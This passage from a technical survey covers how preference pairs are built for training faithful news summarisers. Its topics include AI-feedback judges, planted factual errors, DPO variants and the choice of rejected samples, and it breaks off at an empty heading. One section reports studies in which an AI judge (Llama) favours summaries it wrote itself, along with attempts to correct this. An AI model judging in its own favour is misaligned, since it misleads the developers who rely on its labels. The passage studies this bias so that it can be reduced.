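Both of these methods needed tens of thousands of human comparisons to train the scorer. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) replaced those comparisons with judgements from PaLM 2, a general language model from Google. This approach is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

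Lee and colleagues begin their prompt with instructions, followed by the post and the two summaries, numbered 1 and 2. They first ask the judge to discuss the summaries on the four axes of OpenAI's rubric. They then repeat the prompt with the judge's discussion added and ask for the preferred summary. They read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" instead of having the judge generate an answer, so the label can be, for example, 60% to 40%, which preserves some of the judge's uncertainty.

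The largest PaLM 2 model agreed with the human label on 78.0% of pairs with this prompt, and on 76.1% when it was simply asked which summary was better. Adding worked examples lowered agreement, which fell to 69.8% with eight examples and no discussion. Lee and colleagues compare the 78% with the 73% to 77% agreement among people in the OpenAI project, but they tested the judge only on pairs where the human labeller was very confident, which are easier to judge.

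The order of the summaries also affects the judge's answer. Lee and colleagues showed the judge each pair twice, swapping the summaries the second time, and counted how often it chose the same position both times.

| Judge | Same position preferred | Which position it usually was | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 18% | First | 78.0% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 21% | Second | 73.8% |
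| PaLM 2 Extra Small | 56% | Second | 62.7% |

To reduce this bias, they averaged the two results. Suppose the judge gives the eight-month summary 80% when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. The average is 62.5%, so it is still chosen, but with a weaker label. A stricter option is to drop every pair where the judge's preference changes with the order. With the smallest judge, this would remove more than half of the pairs, which is a good reason to use a larger judge.

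Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on the AI labels and another on the human labels, and used each to train a summariser. People preferred the summariser based on AI labels to the SFT model 71% of the time, and the one based on human labels 73% of the time. When compared directly, the two were preferred equally often. Both wrote longer summaries than the SFT model, and correcting for length lowered their win rates against it to 59% and 61%. AI labels worked about as well as human ones here, at less than a tenth of the estimated cost, but length explains much of the apparent improvement over the SFT model in both cases.

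The evidence on faithfulness is less certain. Lee and colleagues noticed that the human-trained summariser sometimes invented plausible details, such as the writer's age, when the AI-trained one did not, but a blind comparison of 70 examples showed no significant difference in accuracy.

More recent work has the judge label summaries throughout training. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, Qwen2 72B judged new TL;DR summaries as a 7-billion-parameter model wrote them. According to GPT-4 Turbo, DPO with these fresh pairs beat the starting model 78% of the time, against 67% for DPO on a fixed set of pairs. The paper's own method won 98% of the time, and 80% with different models and GPT-5.1 as the evaluator. Instead of using pairs, it gives more weight to summaries that score above the average for the same post. Lee and colleagues' length correction is a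 reason to be careful with all of these figures. Still, fresh pairs have the advantage of including the model's newest mistakes, as OpenAI's later rounds of labelling did.

### Judges that prefer their own summaries

An AI judge may also favour its own summaries. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,000 XSum articles. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 each wrote a one-sentence summary, and Llama then chose between them. One version of the prompt identified Llama's own summary, and another did not. The researchers dropped pairs where Llama's choice changed with the order of the summaries.

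A model's preference for its own summary isn't a bias if that summary is better. To tell bias from justified preference, the researchers took a majority vote among three judges from other model families (Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). They counted Llama's choice as unjustified self-preference if it chose its own summary and the panel chose the other one. When Llama could identify the summary it had written, it chose that summary more often than the panel did.

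People who checked the panel's decisions agreed with 80% of them overall, but with only 44% of those counted as unjustified self-preference. Llama may have been right to prefer its own summary in many of these cases, so the experiment probably overstates the bias.

The remedies were disappointing too. Adding a reminder about the bias to the prompt corrected none of the unjustified choices. DPO on the panel's labels corrected 49% of them and changed only about a tenth of Llama's other choices. Steering vectors, which shift a model's internal activations while it runs, corrected up to 97%, but the versions that did so also reversed 47% to 93% of the choices where Llama had rightly preferred its own summary.

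In FeedSum, Llama 3 70B was one of the 13 summarisers and also the judge in three of the four set-ups, so self-preference may have affected some of those labels. A developer with candidates from several models can reduce this risk by using a judge from a different family. If all the candidates come from the same model, the judge can't favour one model over another, although it may still prefer wording it would have used itself.

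## Writing errors into a good summary to make the rejected one

Every method so far requires judging which of two summaries is better, and annotators, metrics and AI judges all sometimes get it wrong. A developer can avoid this problem by using a good summary as the chosen one and adding errors to a copy to make the rejected one. The developer then knows that the copy is worse and exactly which words are wrong. If the rest of the text stays the same, training on the pair won't accidentally reward length or style.

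The original summary still has to be faithful to its source, and reference summaries often aren't. Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization*, had to correct about 90% of the XSum references they used and 30% of the CNN/DailyMail ones. If a reference contains an invented first name, the rejected copy contains it too, so the model can't learn to avoid it from that pair.

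### Damaging the bridge summary

The chosen summary is again "The council voted 7 to 2 to close the Mill Street bridge for eight months from March while engineers replace corroded supports."

| Operation | Rejected summary |
|---|---|
| Swap a name | The council voted 7 to 2 to close the Station Road bridge for eight months from March while engineers replace corroded supports. |
| Swap a number | The council voted 7 to 2 to close the Mill Street bridge for two months from March while engineers replace corroded supports. |
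| Reverse roles | Engineers voted 7 to 2 to close the Mill Street bridge for eight months from March while the council replaces corroded supports. |
| Alter a relation | The council voted 7 to 2 to close the Mill Street bridge for eight months from March while engineers inspect corroded supports. |
| Add an unsupported cause | The council voted 7 to 2 to close the Mill Street bridge for eight months from March while engineers replace supports corroded by road salt. |
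| Regenerate the ending | The council voted 7 to 2 to close the Mill Street bridge after shop owners complained about its condition. |

Swaps are the easiest to automate. Software finds the names, dates and numbers and replaces one with another of the same type. "Station Road" and "two" both occur in the article, so these are intrinsic errors, while a street from another town would be an extrinsic one. Reversing the roles adds almost no new words, so the score from a metric that compares wording may barely change. The road salt and the invented £4 million are harder for people to catch because nothing in the article contradicts them.

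To regenerate the ending, a model takes the summary up to "bridge" and writes the rest. This produces more varied errors than a list of rules, but the new ending may be true. If the model writes "from March, and drivers will have to use Station Road", the rejected summary is faithful. Swaps can fail in the same way, for example if "councillors" replaces "the council". Someone has to check that the altered summary is false.

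A large language model can also add the errors, given a short instruction. *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data*, a 2025 paper on medical tasks, used GPT-4o to write a "marginally wrong" version of each of about 131,000 outputs, with an error type drawn at random from a list of twelve. The list includes factual inaccuracy and misinterpretation, but also spelling errors, brevity and stylistic issues. A developer making pairs about faithfulness would have to leave out most of the style faults.

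### Contrastive learning on news

The idea is older than DPO. In contrastive learning, a model learns to represent good examples as similar to each other and different from bad ones. Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, applied this to news by adding a second loss to ordinary SFT. For two good summaries i and j of the same article, the loss is

$$\ell_{ij} = -\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(h_i,h_j))}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\text{sim}(h_i,h_k))}$$

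where h is the vector with which the model represents a summary, sim is the cosine similarity, and k runs over all the other summaries of the article, good and bad. The second good summary was the reference after machine translation into German and back.

Suppose the two good summaries have a similarity of 0.9, and a bad one has a similarity of 0.8 to the first. The loss is 0.64. If training pushes the bad summary's similarity down to 0, the loss falls to 0.34. Unlike DPO, this loss doesn't compare the probabilities of whole summaries, so the results don't carry over directly to DPO. But with either method, the developer needs a source of bad summaries.

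Cao and Wang tried several ways of writing errors into reference summaries. One reference summary describes a short-eared owl "found emaciated in Flintshire" that is "now recuperating well". An entity swap replaces Flintshire with Bettisfield, another place in the article. In mask-and-refill, BART fills a gap in the summary without access to the article, and here it puts the owl in a field in South Yorkshire. When the gap covers a whole relation, the owl is "found dead in London" but still recuperating well, a contradiction that a model can reject without the article. In regeneration, the summariser has the article as input and rewrites everything after a certain point in the summary.

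They also used the summariser's own output. In an annotated sample, they had noticed that the model often gave a low probability to the first token of a name or number that was an extrinsic error. In one case, the first token of "Manchester City", which was wrong, had a probability of 0.10. "Wayne", the correct first name of the footballer Rooney, was also missing from the article but had a probability of 0.92. They therefore kept, as rejected summaries, those in which the first token of some name or number fell below a probability threshold.

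The table shows scores from QuestEval, which generates questions from the article and the summary and checks whether each text answers the other's questions.

| Source of the bad summaries | XSum, BART | XSum, PEGASUS | CNN/DailyMail, BART | CNN/DailyMail, PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 33.09 | 32.50 | 50.94 | 50.21 |
| Summaries of other articles | 33.18 | 32.64 | 50.99 | 51.03 |
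| Entity swap | 33.30 | 33.09 | 51.05 | 51.16 |
| Mask and refill a name | 33.32 | 33.09 | 50.98 | 51.13 |
| Mask and refill a relation | 33.35 | 33.06 | 51.03 | 51.17 |
| Regenerate from a name | 33.15 | 33.09 | 51.04 | 50.99 |
| Regenerate from a relation | 33.22 | 33.16 | 50.96 | 51.16 |
| Model's own low-confidence output | 33.35 | 33.21 | 51.05 | 50.85 |

On XSum, the model's own output did best, tied with refilled relations for BART. On CNN/DailyMail the differences were tiny, and with PEGASUS the model's own output came last. Human judges saw a clearer difference on XSum. When the bad examples were BART's own output, they rated its summaries more factual than the SFT model's in 31% of cases and less factual in 7%. When the bad examples were summaries of other articles, the figures were 22% and 10%. On CNN/DailyMail the two kinds of bad example did equally well, so even completely irrelevant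 summaries were good enough there. The judges didn't rate any model that had learned from planted errors with this loss.

Mixing sources helped a little. With BART on CNN/DailyMail, adding entity swaps to the model's own output raised QuestEval from 51.05 to 51.32, the best score of any combination.

*CO2Sum* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) focuses on which words to change. It deletes parts of a reference summary and uses a language model to measure how well the remaining text predicts a related sentence in the article. The fragment that predicts the sentence best should contain the key facts, so the method replaces words in that fragment with similar words from the article, such as "letter" with "request".

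They tested this on CNN/DailyMail with QAGS, another metric based on questions and answers. BART scored 70.2 without bad summaries, 70.7 when they replaced random words, 72.2 when they replaced names and 72.8 with their own method. Making new replacements during training raised this to 73.2. That result came from replacing 15% of the words. Replacing 30% lowered the score to 71.4, and replacing 40% lowered it to 69.8, slightly below the score without bad summaries.

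An ordinary loss over all the words made training unstable, since most words were the same in both summaries, so they compared probabilities only at the replaced positions. QAGS was 73.2 with this restriction and 71.6 without it. The restriction is possible because the positions of planted errors are known, information that DPO normally discards.

*FactPEGASUS* (Wan and Bansal, 2022) makes bad summaries by swapping names for others of the same type. For an article reporting that the footballer Mikel Arteta has taken up a coaching role, the intrinsic swap replaces his name with Manuel Pellegrini's, which appears in the article, and the extrinsic swap replaces it with Wenger's, which doesn't. On XSum, 59.3% of sentences had an error by an automatic metric when the model was trained without bad summaries, compared with 57.6% with intrinsic swaps and 59.1% with extrinsic ones.

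Removing unsupported names from the references did far more, lowering the share to 39.0%. Adding the intrinsic swaps to the corrected references lowered it only slightly further, to 38.9%. A developer with time for only one of these jobs should fix the chosen summaries.

### TrueBrief: planted errors with DPO

In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) used DPO to train small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on pairs in which the chosen summary was the reference and the rejected one contained planted errors.

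The procedure has two steps. Software first extracts the names, dates and numbers from the reference, and a language model supplies "a close but different value" for some of them. Llama 3.1 8B then paraphrases one or more sentences. The prompt, which doesn't mention errors, asks for the same meaning but invites the model to add "relevant details or insights", which the article usually won't support.

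After the first step, the bridge summary might read, "The council voted 6 to 3 to close the Mill Street bridge for nine months from March while engineers replace corroded supports." After the second, it might end with "replace corroded supports that have worried residents for years". Lakara and colleagues call the errors added in the first step intrinsic and those added in the second extrinsic. Llama paraphrases one sentence in the mild version and at least half of the sentences in the heavy version, so the two versions would be the same for a one-sentence summary like this one.

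To measure faithfulness, GPT-4o splits each summary into single statements and checks them against the source. The score is the share of supported statements. These are the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model:

| Errors in the rejected summaries | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None injected | 0.73 |
| Intrinsic only | 0.71 |
| Intrinsic and heavy extrinsic | 0.71 |
| Intrinsic and mild extrinsic | 0.77 |
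| Intrinsic, mild and heavy extrinsic | 0.74 |

Lakara and colleagues conclude that the errors have to be varied but restrained. If too much of the rejected summary changes, they argue, the model learns the style of the chosen summary instead of its faithfulness. This is plausible because a heavily paraphrased summary is mostly in Llama's wording, while the chosen one is in a journalist's.

The evidence is weak, however. The 0.77 has a standard deviation of 0.04, and in the paper's fuller results, the model scored 0.74 before training and 0.75 after SFT, so the gain is no bigger than the random variation. The low score for intrinsic errors alone may also be due to chance, so it isn't a good reason to give up on swaps.

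They also tried three rejected summaries per article, one with a single sentence paraphrased, one with half the sentences and one with all of them. One variant paired each rejected summary separately with the chosen one, and two others combined all three in the loss. The table gives the best result from these variants for each model size.

| Model size | Before training | SFT | DPO, one rejected | DPO, three rejected |
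|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | not tested |

Using one rejected summary worked at least as well as using three at every size tested. Extra pairs might still help in other cases, because two of the three summaries were the heavy kind that seemed to do harm anyway.

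The advantage over SFT disappears at 3 billion parameters. One possible reason is that scores at that size are already so high that this metric can detect little further improvement. A high score does not rule out errors, though, since summaries that people had marked as containing an unsupported statement still averaged 0.81. Another possible reason is that the larger models had stopped making the kind of mistake that the method inserts.

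### What larger models get wrong

Feng, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factual Consistency of News Summarization by Contrastive Preference Optimization*, report that large language models make fewer silly mistakes than BART and T5 but more sophisticated ones, in which they impose cause and effect, add false details or overgeneralise.

A large model summarizing the bridge story is unlikely to get the name of the closed bridge wrong, but it might write, "Shops will lose trade because drivers have to cross at Station Road." The article says only that shop owners near the bridge expect to lose trade, and doesn't connect this with the diversion. Swapping names or numbers can't produce this kind of error, so a developer would have to ask a language model to add an unsupported causal link or to extend a claim about some people to everyone.

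Feng and colleagues' contrastive preference optimisation trains a model to separate its tendency to write faithful content from its tendency to fabricate. They add a probing-based training method to make the model better at telling the two apart, and report that its summaries became significantly more reliable.

The balance between intrinsic and extrinsic errors has changed too. Extrinsic errors dominated in the BART and PEGASUS summaries that Cao and Wang annotated in 2021. According to *HALoGEN* (2025), 83% of the errors that more capable models make in summaries come from misreading the source, and 17% bring in an outside fact. But in 50 samples from OLMo 7B, a smaller open model, 46% of the errors were extrinsic. It makes sense to read about 50 summaries from the model in training and plant errors in roughly the proportions found there.

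### Are planted errors too easy to spot?

The main objection to this method is that a model may learn to avoid mistakes it would never have made. Tam and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on news. They took 500 XSum articles, each with a faithful summary, and measured how often 23 language models scored that summary above an unfaithful one. Some unfaithful summaries came from summarisation models, and others came from the editing rules behind FactCC, which swap names, numbers, dates and pronouns or negate a verb.

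When the score was the average log-probability per token, the models ranked the faithful reference above the edited summary in 93% to 98% of pairs, but above the model-written summary with an error in only 24% to 34%. This gap doesn't strongly support the objection, because most of it is due to the models assigning higher probability to machine-written text than to a journalist's. Even when the model-written summary was faithful, they ranked the reference above it in only 16% to 24% of pairs.

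Tam and colleagues' preferred score corrects for this by subtracting the summary's log-probability without the article, so it measures how much the article helps to predict the summary.

| Models | Faithful summary beats edited error | Faithful summary beats model-written error |
|---|---|---|
| 17 GPT, BLOOM and OPT models | 64–75% | 69–75% |
| 4 T0 and FLAN-T5 models | 87–90% | 47–64% |

The edited errors were about as hard as the model-written ones for the first group, but much easier for the second group, which had been trained on both news datasets. Developers usually run SFT before DPO, so their models are probably more like the second group, and the objection has some force.

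The type of edit also matters. With this score, BLOOM preferred the faithful summary in 83% of pairs when the other summary had a negated verb, but in only 68% when it had a wrong number and 60% when it had a wrong date. Tam and colleagues note that the edited summaries are often not fluent. Dates and numbers can be changed without making a sentence less fluent, so they are better candidates than negation for creating rejected summaries.

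The summarisation models also scored each other's errors. Each model did worst on its own errors, which is unsurprising, since a model writes text to which it assigns high probability. These are also the errors that training most needs to make less likely.

A small calculation shows why this matters for DPO. Suppose that after "close the Mill Street bridge for", a model gives "three" a probability of 55%, "eight" 40%, "nine" 1% and all other words together 4%. Suppose also that one training step multiplies the chosen word's probability by 1.22 and the rejected word's by 0.82, and that the model then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%.

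| Pair | "Eight" after the step | "Three" after the step |
|---|---|---|
| "Eight" over a planted "nine" | 45% | 51% |
| "Eight" over the model's own "three" | 49% | 46% |

Both pairs help because both raise the probability of "eight", but only the second acts directly on the model's actual mistake. After one training step on that pair, the model already gives the right number a higher probability than the wrong one.

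Research on models that describe images supports this. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports that a model's dominant errors keep a high probability after DPO on pairs from other sources, while pairs built from the model's own output suppress them directly. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) also shows that DPO can hardly learn a chosen response if the starting model gives it almost no probability. When errors are planted, the chosen text is often a human reference that the model would be very unlikely to write. Running SFT on the chosen texts before DPO reduces this problem.

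Some evidence does support writing errors into good summaries. Zhu, Lau and Qi (2024), in *Factual Dialogue Summarization via Learning from Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT write three good summaries of each everyday conversation and then add errors to each one. The altered versions were better when the prompt also asked ChatGPT to explain the errors. For BART on one dataset, AlignScore rose from 82 with human references alone to 87 when ChatGPT's good summaries were added, and to 91 when the altered ones were added too.

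Errors written by a language model can therefore help, but most of the gain came from the good summaries, which added 7.7 points on average over three models and two datasets. The altered summaries added another 1.7. Zhu and colleagues didn't compare the altered summaries with the models' own errors.

*Teaching with Lies* (2025) does make that comparison. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned more from planted errors, which were carefully selected false answers written by a language model, than from ordinary failed answers. However, the model was trained to detect errors, not to write. A detector has to recognise every kind of mistake, whereas a summariser only has to avoid the ones it tends to make.

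*HalluPeer* (2026) trained a detector only on errors planted in reviews of scientific papers, then tested it on 1,161 real reviews with 20 genuine errors. The detector found all 20, but its false-positive rate was 22%, which would mean about 250 false alarms. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of many datasets of planted errors, warns that good performance on planted errors doesn't necessarily carry over to natural ones.

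*Mycelium* also describes a compromise, in which the model makes the error itself under conditions that encourage it. For the bridge story, a developer could delete the sentence with "eight months" before the model summarises the article. If the model then guesses a duration, a wrong guess is an error that is plausible to the model. The developer would still have to check the guess against the full article, since it could be right.

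It is better to use natural errors where they are available and plant errors only when there are none. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) does this for a task in which a model extracts the shared and conflicting parts of two narratives. The rejected answer is normally one of the model's own wrong outputs. If none is suitable, the researchers make a small change to the correct answer, using plausible material from the same two narratives, and drop the example if this doesn't produce a valid error. For news, this would mean first sampling several summaries of each article and checking them for errors. If the model always summarises an article correctly, one of those summaries could be given a planted error of a kind the model makes on other articles.

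## How far apart the two summaries should be

A developer who samples many summaries of an article can pick a rejected summary that is close to the chosen one or far from it. Published results seem to disagree on which is better, partly because "far" can refer to three different quantities.

The quality gap is how much better the chosen summary is than the rejected one, as measured by a judge or a score. Surface similarity is how much wording the two summaries share. The likelihood of the rejected summary is the probability the starting model gives it, usually averaged over its tokens so that a long summary doesn't look unlikely just because of its length.

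The chosen summary of the bridge story is still "The council voted 7 to 2 to close the Mill Street bridge for eight months from March while engineers replace corroded supports." The likelihoods in the table are guesses for a typical summariser.

| Rejected summary | Quality gap | Shared wording | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same sentence with "three months" | Large | 21 of 22 words | High |
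| The same sentence with "ninety months" | Large | 21 of 22 words | Very low |
| The same sentence with "as engineers" for "while engineers" | None | 21 of 22 words | High |
| Councillors have agreed, by 7 votes to 2, on an eight-month shutdown of the Mill Street bridge from March so that its corroded supports can be replaced. | None | Low | Fairly high |
| United won 2–0 at home on Saturday. | Very large | Almost none | Very low |

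The two summaries in a pair can differ greatly in quality with almost no difference in wording. For example, a wrong duration changes one word in 22 but makes the summary unfaithful. Rewording a summary while keeping the same facts creates no quality gap.

In most experiments, the differences in quality, wording and likelihood between the two summaries change together. The worst of many samples usually has different wording from the best one and a lower likelihood, so a researcher who picks a rejected summary from lower in the ranking changes all three at once.

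### Why the worst sample is a poor choice

A common way to build preference pairs for chat models is to sample five responses to a prompt, score them with a reward model and pair the best with the worst. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested whether more samples would help. They trained base and instruct versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and measured their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 general instructions.

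Choosing the best and worst from a larger set of responses didn't consistently improve results. The instruct version of Llama had a win rate of 23.8% before training and 45.2% after DPO on the best and worst of 5 responses. The win rate was 46.9% with 20 responses, but only 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

To find out why, Xiao and colleagues fitted a bell curve to the rewards of 200 responses per prompt. They kept the best response, the worst one, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. These seven responses make 21 possible pairings, and Xiao and colleagues trained all four models on each. The next table shows the win rates when the best response was always the chosen one.

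| Rejected response | Llama base | Llama instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 200 | 16.8% | 43.1% | 15.9% | 33.5% |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 19.1% | 48.1% | 19.6% | 34.2% |
| 1 below | 18.6% | 47.8% | 17.3% | 31.7% |
| At the mean | 17.8% | 47.7% | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| 1 above | 17.6% | 38.1% | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| 2 above | 10.6% | 25.9% | 8.0% | 19.8% |

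They recommend the response two standard deviations below the mean, roughly the fifth from the bottom of 200. It gave the best result for all four models, but for Llama instruct, anything from there up to the mean worked about equally well. A win rate near 48% on 805 instructions has a standard error of almost 2 points, so small differences could be due to chance.

The more summaries are sampled, the worse the lowest-scoring one tends to be. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of 5 is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 200 is 2.7 below. For the bridge story, the worst of five summaries might be an ordinary weak one that says "three months", while the worst of 200 might be an outlier that breaks off halfway through a sentence.

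When there are too few samples to estimate the distribution, Xiao and colleagues use the lowest-scoring of five samples in place of one at the recommended position. By the figures above, that sample is on average closer to one standard deviation below the mean than to two, but this hardly matters if results vary so little around the peak. When the rejected response was the lowest of five, results mostly kept improving as they picked the chosen response from larger pools, up to 200 samples.

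They argue that outliers give poor results because DPO soon stops learning from them. The gradient weight shrinks as the margin grows, and best-against-worst pairs did reach the lowest training loss of the six sets they compared. However, their derivation puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, which doesn't contain those scores. Every pair starts with a margin of 0, however bad the rejected response is. They must therefore also assume that the model separates pairs with a large reward gap fastest.

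Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, make a similar argument about trivially poor responses and state this assumption explicitly. They rewrote unclear instructions before sampling, and the win rate of Llama 3 8B after DPO rose from 11.9% to 18.8%. But clearer instructions improve the best responses as well as the worst, so the gain doesn't show how much better rejected responses contributed.

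Labels are less reliable when the gap is small. A scorer like the one Pace and colleagues used to rank summaries is right on 72.5% of random pairs. If quality and scoring errors both follow bell curves, it would be right about 73% of the time when two scores are one standard deviation apart, 89% at two and 99% at four. The best of 200 responses and a response two standard deviations above the mean are only about 0.7 standard deviations apart, so about a third of the labels for such pairs would be wrong. The bottom row of the table may therefore reflect wrong labels as much as a lack of contrast. With human labels, the share of annotators who agree also indicates how large the gap is.

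Pace and colleagues got their best results by pairing the best and worst of 64 summaries, but they were training a reward model. A reward model has to give unusually bad summaries low scores, because a summariser trained against it may start to produce them. A summariser trained with DPO gains little from learning to avoid text it almost never writes.

The advice about standard deviations may not apply to faithfulness in news summaries, because faithfulness scores often don't follow a bell curve. If 180 of 200 summaries are faithful and 20 give the wrong duration, the scores form two clusters. It then makes more sense to use a typical unfaithful summary as the rejected one than to look for a summary at a particular distance from the mean.

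### Using the size of the gap in the loss

Instead of selecting pairs by their quality gap, a developer can change the loss to take the gap into account. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* does this by subtracting a number from the margin m:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m-\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \alpha\log(q_c-q_r)$$

Here q_c and q_r are the quality scores of the chosen and rejected summaries, and α sets the strength of the offset. Suppose α is 1 and annotators gave the eight-month summary 7 out of 7 and the three-month one 3. The offset is log 4, or 1.39, which raises the gradient weight at the start of training from 0.5 to 0.8. Training also pushes the summaries apart for longer. If the scores differ by one point, the offset is 0 and the loss is the same as in plain DPO.

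The researchers tested the offset version of DPO with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on TL;DR summaries that OpenAI's labellers had scored from 1 to 7. GPT-4 compared summaries of 100 posts from the offset version and plain DPO. The offset version won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons at five sampling temperatures. With 100 posts, the standard error is 5 points, so only the 62% result is more than two standard errors from an even split.

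The benefit of the offset was clearer in training a model to write less toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, plain DPO barely reduced toxicity, while DPO with an offset cut it almost in half.

Offsets may cause problems if the worst samples are outliers. Pairs that use these samples as the rejected summary have the largest score differences, so the offset requires the model to separate them by the widest margin. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, such pairs worked less well than pairs whose rejected response was two standard deviations below the mean. It would be sensible to remove broken summaries before applying an offset.

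Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, deal with the other end of the scale. Bradley-Terry has no outcome for "equally good", so plain DPO has to treat the pair with "while" and "as" as a win for one of them. They replaced it with two older models of paired comparisons that allow ties. In the Rao-Kupper model, with their settings, the probabilities are

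$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(m-\log 3), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 8\,\sigma(m-\log 3)\,\sigma(-m-\log 3)$$

At a margin of 0, a tie has a 50% chance and each summary has a 25% chance of winning. For a pair labelled as a tie, the loss is lowest at that margin, so training counteracts any preference the model develops for "while". For a clear win, the loss is the same as the offset loss with a fixed offset of log 3, about 1.1. The other model, by Davidson, uses a different formula for ties but has a similar effect.

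The TL;DR comparisons don't mark ties, so Chen and colleagues first ran ordinary DPO on all the comparisons and then, for each post, treated the pair with the smallest margin as a tie. This gave about 14,000 near-ties, or 15% of the data. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and used an automatic judge to compare its summaries with 256 human-written ones.

They also measured drift from the starting model as the average log-ratio of the trained model's summaries. The low-drift column below compares runs with drift between 5.8 and 7.6. The last column gives the best result at any β.

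| Loss | Training pairs | Win rate at low drift | Best win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Clear pairs only | 59.0% | 71.5% |
| DPO | Clear pairs and near-ties | 57.8% | 69.5% |
| Rao-Kupper | Clear pairs and near-ties | 65.6% | 68.0% |
| Davidson | Clear pairs and near-ties | 64.8% | 71.5% |

Adding near-ties, pairs whose summaries are almost equally good, made plain DPO slightly worse, although differences of 2 points are within the margin of error. The new losses didn't beat the best result of plain DPO on clear pairs, but they did better when the model had to stay close to its starting point. A developer who doesn't need that can leave near-ties out.

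Selecting ties by their small margin after DPO is a concern for factual pairs. A small margin may mean that two summaries are equally good, or that the model has failed to learn the difference. The eight-month and three-month summaries share almost all their words, so their margin could easily be small. If a developer labelled that pair as a tie, training would teach the model not to prefer the right duration over the wrong one. Swapping the labels of all the near-ties didn't hurt plain DPO (60.9% against 58.6%), which suggests that most of them really were close in overall quality. But a minority could still have real factual differences.

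### Likely and unlikely rejected summaries

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* that, for code and mathematics, a model's own mistakes are not the best ones to train on, although they seem the obvious choice because the model would otherwise repeat them.

They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to solve programming problems. They first trained each model with SFT on correct solutions by GPT-4o, then with DPO on 24,248 other problems. In each DPO pair, the chosen response was a correct GPT-4o solution and the rejected one was a solution that failed at least one test. Only the source of the rejected solutions varied. The table gives the share of solutions that worked, averaged over four samples for each of 5,000 new problems.

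| Model size | Before DPO | More SFT on the chosen solutions | DPO, model's own wrong solutions | DPO, smaller models' wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 55.6% | 56.3% | 52.7% | 57.4–58.5% |
| 14 billion | 60.2% | 60.9% | 58.2% | 61.6–62.6% |
| 32 billion | 62.9% | 64.5% | 63.1% | 64.7–65.5% |
| 72 billion | 65.2% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 66.7–67.5% |

Wrong solutions from every smaller model worked better as rejected examples than the model's own wrong solutions. Training on their own wrong solutions made the two smallest models worse than they had been before DPO. Smaller models also need less computing power to generate text. But the accuracy advantage was much smaller with greedy decoding. At 72 billion parameters, models trained on smaller models' mistakes solved 68.1% to 68.6% of the problems, against 68.0% for the model trained on its own mistakes. The smaller advantage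 matters for summarisers because they often use greedy decoding or beam search.

Cai and colleagues suspected that the model's own mistakes were too likely under the starting model, and tested this separately for the 14-billion-parameter model. They generated eight wrong solutions per problem from each source and picked a relatively likely one, a relatively unlikely one and a random one. They kept a problem only if all three solutions passed the same share of tests and differed in length by at most 32 tokens. With solutions by the 1.5-billion-parameter model, unlikely ones gave a score of 63.1%, compared with 61.9% for likely ones. For every source, unlikely solutions also did better than random ones.

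This test is especially useful because it keeps the quality gap roughly constant, but it doesn't control for similarity to the chosen solution. The starting model has learned to write like GPT-4o, so the wrong solutions it gives a high probability probably also look more like GPT-4o's correct ones. The researchers' own example has this problem. The task is to find the largest number in a list. A program that returns the larger of zero and the list's largest number is nearly right, while one that returns the smallest number is much more clearly wrong.

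Low likelihood alone doesn't make a rejected response useful. For the 14-billion-parameter model, gibberish of the same length as the rejected solutions gave 60.9%, no better than more SFT on the chosen solutions. Wrong solutions to other problems gave 62.0%, and wrong solutions to the same problem gave 62.6%. Solutions with their words shuffled still gave 61.7%, so part of the benefit came from vocabulary typical of code.

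Several things about this result may not carry over to news summaries:

- Tests showed that every rejected solution was wrong. A small model's summary may be perfectly faithful, so someone would have to check it.
- One bug can make a whole program fail, while a summary with one false detail is usually mostly true. News training often needs to correct that detail without changing the rest.
- A smaller summariser makes mistakes that a larger one has outgrown, such as naming the wrong bridge. It also has its own style, and the larger model might learn to avoid the style instead of the errors.
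- Many different programs solve the same problem, so it may not matter much which wrong ones a model learns to avoid. If a summariser keeps adding unsupported causes, training has to make that habit less likely.

*AIR* (2025), which also used general tasks, suggests a compromise. It kept the distribution of quality gaps the same and varied which models wrote the two responses. Pairs with one response from the model in training and one from another model scored 2.56 points higher than pairs with both from the model in training, and 1.38 points higher than pairs with both from other models. For news, this could mean pairing an unfaithful summary by the summariser in training with a faithful one by a stronger model.

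### How near-identical pairs can backfire

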